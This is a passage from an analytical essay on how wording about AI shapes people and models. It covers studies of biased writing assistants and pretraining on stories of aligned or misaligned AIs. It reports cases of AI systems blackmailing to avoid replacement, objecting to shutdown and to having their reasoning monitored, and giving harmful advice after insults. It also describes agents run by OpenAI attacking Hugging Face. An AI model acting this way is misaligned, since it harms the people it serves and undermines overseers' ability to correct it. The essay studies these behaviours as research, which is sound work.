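Yakura and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already spreading. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, and found almost no acceleration on average. Changes in what the podcasts discussed are also unlikely to explain the shift. Use of words like "vaccine" and "GPU" rose and fell with events, but nothing about language models gives people more reason to say "meticulous".

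The podcasts can't show how speakers picked up the words. A host might have got "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article ChatGPT helped write, or from a guest. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words like "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences, where the same people write the abstracts and give the talks. But researchers often prepare talks from written notes, which a model may have edited, so the podcasts are better evidence that people have adopted the words in their own speech.

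Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if it had used the synonym. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot's word choice must have caused the difference. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, since everything happened in one session.

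Only 15 participants (3%) noticed anything systematic about the chatbot's vocabulary, which supports the claim that words influence people unnoticed. But the influence was on their choice of words. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" needn't believe anything new about what she is drinking from, and Locke would say that she has attached a different sound to the same idea. Yakura and colleagues ask whether people might pick up associations and ways of thinking in the same way, but neither the podcasts nor the game can show whether they do. They also note that people adopt words from human partners to a similar extent. ChatGPT is new in that so many people talk to one company's system at once.

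### Opinions that shift during writing

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and his colleagues tested whether a writing assistant can change people's opinions as well as their words. Across two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested completions that favoured one side. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The study's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that participants' attitudes, surveyed afterwards, had moved towards the assistant's position.

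Participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task, and that "nothing helped".

These experiments support the claim that people are influenced without noticing better than the report on crime in Addison did, because the researchers looked at whether people had noticed a change in themselves. But the assistant supplied one-sided text, which may persuade people whoever writes it. The experiments are evidence about the technology, particularly about receiving somebody else's argument in the middle of one's own sentence. Barandiaran and Almendros had predicted that a writer would take such text as her own. The experiments are not evidence about whether it matters that people say an assistant "thinks" or "suggests".

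The researchers had also slanted the assistant on purpose. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analyses 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant that took a side on whether social media is good for society, gives a reason to think the results matter for ordinary assistants too. Even an assistant that avoids overt political content has to select some examples and arguments over others. Those selections could favour one side on one occasion and the other side on the next, so everyday use may not move a whole population's opinions in one direction. Science News reports the possibility of such a shift as a concern.

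An assistant can also change what readers think the writer believes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to each write paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, her notes or her finished text. She could edit this paragraph until it expressed her opinion. About 10,000 readers rated both versions on 29 attributes without knowing which paragraphs involved AI.

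On scales from 0 to 100, the assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and readers found the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Readers also thought the writers were better educated and had higher incomes. All three models had similar effects. Giving the model a whole paragraph to improve reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

Readers' ratings varied less for the assisted paragraphs than for the unassisted ones on 22 of the 29 attributes. One reason is that the assistants changed the weakest writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unconfident gained about 18 points for confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. This is good evidence that assisted writers look more alike to readers, but not that they think more alike, because two people with different views and different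 degrees of certainty can approve similar paragraphs.

The writers could edit the text but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the assisted version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it better reflected their opinion. Yet most had said they wouldn't want an assistant to make their politics seem more extreme. In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues showed 669 new writers warnings about such effects. These writers edited and preferred the assisted text about as often as the first group, perhaps because they thought a clearer paragraph was worth a small distortion.

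This result is awkward for the view that words simply express a writer's finished thoughts. The writer read the paragraph and judged that it said what she meant, yet it gave readers a different impression of her than her own words did. A defender of that view can easily explain this by saying that she approved words her readers connected with slightly different ideas. Locke warned that people seldom check whether others connect the same ideas with their words.

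### People who see themselves as language models

The vocabulary of AI may also change how people describe their own minds, as when Altman called himself and his readers stochastic parrots. Capraro (2026) names this general tendency in *LLMorphism*, defining it as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model".

Capraro proposes two ways in which the belief that humans think like language models might spread. In the first, which he calls analogical transfer, people notice that models write like humans and infer that humans must think like models. The inference is invalid, because different processes can produce similar sentences. In the second, which he calls metaphorical availability, terms such as "training data", "prompting" and "hallucination" become familiar, so they come to mind easily when people want to describe a bad memory or a sudden idea. Freire and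 colleagues similarly suggest that seeing machines as humanlike can lead people to see humans as machinelike.

Capraro suggests that a manager who comes to think of her staff as producers of likely text might find it more natural to replace them with software. He also suggests that a teacher might accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding, that a doctor might attend to what patients say and miss how they look, and that people might hold one another less responsible if they thought of actions as outputs. Each of these could happen for other reasons. For example, managers replaced workers with machines long before language models existed.

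Capraro offers hypotheses about LLMorphism and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common it is or what effects it has. There is no questionnaire to measure it, and he lists developing one as the first task. It is also unclear who is most likely to hold the belief. Heavy users of language models might be more prone to it, or they might know enough about how models differ from people to resist it. Researchers could begin to find out by randomly assigning some people to use a model and then asking all the participants how human thinking works.

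The definition of LLMorphism makes it hard to measure with a questionnaire. Capraro allows that people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, so only an exaggerated version of the comparison counts as LLMorphism. Someone who agrees that "people often say what usually comes next" may have the bias or may just be right. A questionnaire could include the stronger claim that all thinking is a matter of predicting words, which is mistaken because the patients with aphasia could reason after losing their language.

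### What models learn from stories about AI

Descriptions of AI affect AI systems because developers use them as training text. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs resist being switched off, and then produce text in which it resists. This would be expected under the persona selection model, in which the assistant persona is built from characters in the training data.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. One collection was ordinary web text, and the researchers removed most discussion of AI from another. They made two more by adding invented documents in which AIs face a high-stakes decision. These documents made up about 1% of the total. In one collection the AIs choose the misaligned option, meaning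 one that goes against what people want from them, and in the other they choose the aligned option.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and must decide whether the successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned answer. There were two sets of questions, and the added documents drew on the situations in only one of them.

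| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Since the models otherwise had the same design, the difference in training text probably caused the differences in their answers. The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Stories about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that extended to new situations, while stories about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that did not extend to new situations. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

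Post-training reduced the effect without removing it. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on writing about aligned AIs chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so gloomy writing about AI doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it.

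In March 2026, OpenAI researchers repeated part of the work with a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). They trained copies of it on 230,000 of the same documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs, then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code. On the original multiple-choice questions, the documents about aligned AIs still helped, though less than before. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had no consistently different effect, and models trained on either kind did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. When the models worked on tasks as agents, average scores didn't differ significantly.

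One explanation OpenAI suggests is that any document about aligned and misaligned behaviour may make the difference between them more prominent to the model, whichever behaviour the AI in the story chooses. If so, the effect depends on whether the training text discusses the subject, not on whether it portrays AIs favourably. OpenAI gave its models no safety training, so the result may not carry over to a finished assistant. The result is still a good reason not to treat the fall from 45% to 9% as a forecast for commercial models.

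Anthropic has more encouraging results with Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used several tests, including one in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They suspected that the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mostly changed the character called Claude.

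Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The effect of the constitution documents also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the likely source of the original behaviour, but they didn't remove it from the training text to check. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closer to such a check, because the filter removed text about evil AI characters such as HAL 9000. But it also removed most other writing about AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction.

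A description of what a model is supposed to value can also change what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, then trained them on identical examples. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The documents had this effect because developers deliberately included them in training, much as the designers of the Coordinator built a theory of language into their email program.

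### Does the wording matter, or the story?

All these experiments changed what the AIs in the text did or valued. A critic who objects to "the model thinks" makes a narrower claim about which words to use for the same behaviour. Researchers could test how that choice of words affects models by writing every document twice, once saying that the system "wanted" to avoid shutdown and once saying that its outputs made shutdown less likely, and training a model on each version.

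The closest example is in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which describes experiments with stories about people. In each story, one character helps another with either a spreadsheet or a personal trouble such as grief. The dialogue stays the same across versions, and only the narration changes. When somebody mentions a spreadsheet, the helper reaches for the keyboard at once in one version and pauses mid-keystroke in another. The helper never states a preference and gives good advice either way. After training on 4,000 stories in which the body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, the model Kimi-K2.6 was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

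The way a text describes a character can change a model's choices even when the character says the same things. Hou and colleagues found that changing the wording of articles about AI had little effect on people. But their participants read only a few pages, whereas the training adjusted the model's weights over thousands of stories. The narration in those stories also implied something new about the character, and changing "thinks" to "computes" may not imply anything new about AI.

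The same work gives a reason to doubt that writing about AI has a special effect on models. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about human helpers, none of which mentioned an AI. In 100 of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

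The assistant seems to pick up habits from characters that resemble it. In one set of stories, helpful characters abruptly mentioned bees when somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters mentioned crows. After training, the assistant tended to mention bees. When the researchers told the model to play an unhelpful character, it was more likely to pick up habits from the unhelpful people in the stories. If this is right, the assistant would still have plenty of characters to imitate even if every human-like description of AI were replaced with a mechanical one, since the rest of the training text is full of people.

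Training a model to claim an inner life can also change what else it says. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained models on claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a wish for lasting memory and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, none of which appeared in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two models with public weights, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks. If a company trained its assistant to claim feelings, the assistant might also object to being shut down. Those objections would be poor evidence of feelings, as was LaMDA's stated fear of being shut down.

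These results are the strongest support so far for the idea that words about AI help to make AI what it is. They depend on the fact that language models are trained on text, which can include descriptions of AI. Calling a bridge lazy doesn't weaken it, because engineers don't build bridges out of descriptions. Unlike a promise, which binds the neighbour as soon as he makes it, a story about an AI has no effect on a model until somebody trains the model on it.

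### A law about human-like services

Words about models also affect the world through legislation. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services came into force on July 15, 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft for comment in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and interact with users emotionally. It required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI, not a person, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ from the draft, so the draft is better evidence of what the regulator wanted to control than of each duty companies now have.

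The draft's definition concerns what Freire and colleagues call anthropomorphic design. It applies to a service that simulates a personality, so a regulator can use it without deciding whether anything in the machine has one. The reminder that the user is dealing with AI even helps prevent users from mistaking the service for a person. Lawmakers can therefore regulate human-like products in human terms without accepting that the products are communicative agents.

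Once such a definition becomes law, its wording has the kind of consequences Austin described. A provider whose product fits the definition takes on new duties and may also change the product. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post ran the headline "ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom". If the companies acted because of the rules, the legal definition helped determine which products people in China could use.

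It is harder to show that everyday talk about AI led to the rules. Regulators may have worried because people kept calling chatbots friends and companions, or because they learned how long people spend with these services, whatever anyone called them. To tell which, we would need evidence from how officials drafted the rules, or a comparison with a country where people use similar products but talk about them differently.

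### Who did it, grammatically

The choice of a sentence's subject matters most when something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The titles of three accounts published the next month present the agents differently.

| Source | Words in the title | What the title presents as acting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" | Nobody, since it names two companies and an event |
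| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems | "agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" | The agents, whose conduct is the subject of the investigation |
| The news agency AFP | "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report" | The agents, as the subject of "coordinated" |

OpenAI's title doesn't show which company's systems attacked the other, though it puts OpenAI's name first. That omission may be ordinary practice for a technical report. AFP's headline leaves the company out, so someone who reads only the headline might picture 700 machines acting on their own. METR's title credits the agents with reasoning and collaboration, but an investigator trying to find out how many systems worked together needs some way to describe them separately from the company that ran them.

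Hou and colleagues distinguish two features that make AI sound human in such sentences. One is a verb that people mostly use for human activity, such as "craft" instead of "produce". The other is making the AI the agent of the action instead of a tool someone uses. To make a text less anthropomorphic, they would change "AI is crafting content" to "AI is being used to produce content".

This method gives a misleading result when applied to the attack. "OpenAI used AI agents to attack Hugging Face" treats the agents as tools, which suggests that the company intended the attack. "Agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face" is more accurate, although it describes the agents in more human terms. It identifies what carried out the attack and who was in charge of the agents, and it leaves open whether the agents intended anything.

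Timaite and Castelle worry that a company can benefit when people regard its product as the one that acted. But making the product the subject of a sentence doesn't by itself excuse anyone. If a newspaper reports that a dog bit a postman, readers still hold the owner responsible, because they know that dogs have owners and what the owner should have done. Readers of AFP's headline can make the same judgement only if they know that somebody was running the agents. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording didn't noticeably change how people ranked a developer's responsibility, but the articles in their study weren't about an attack, and leaving the developer out of a headline removes more information than changing a verb does.
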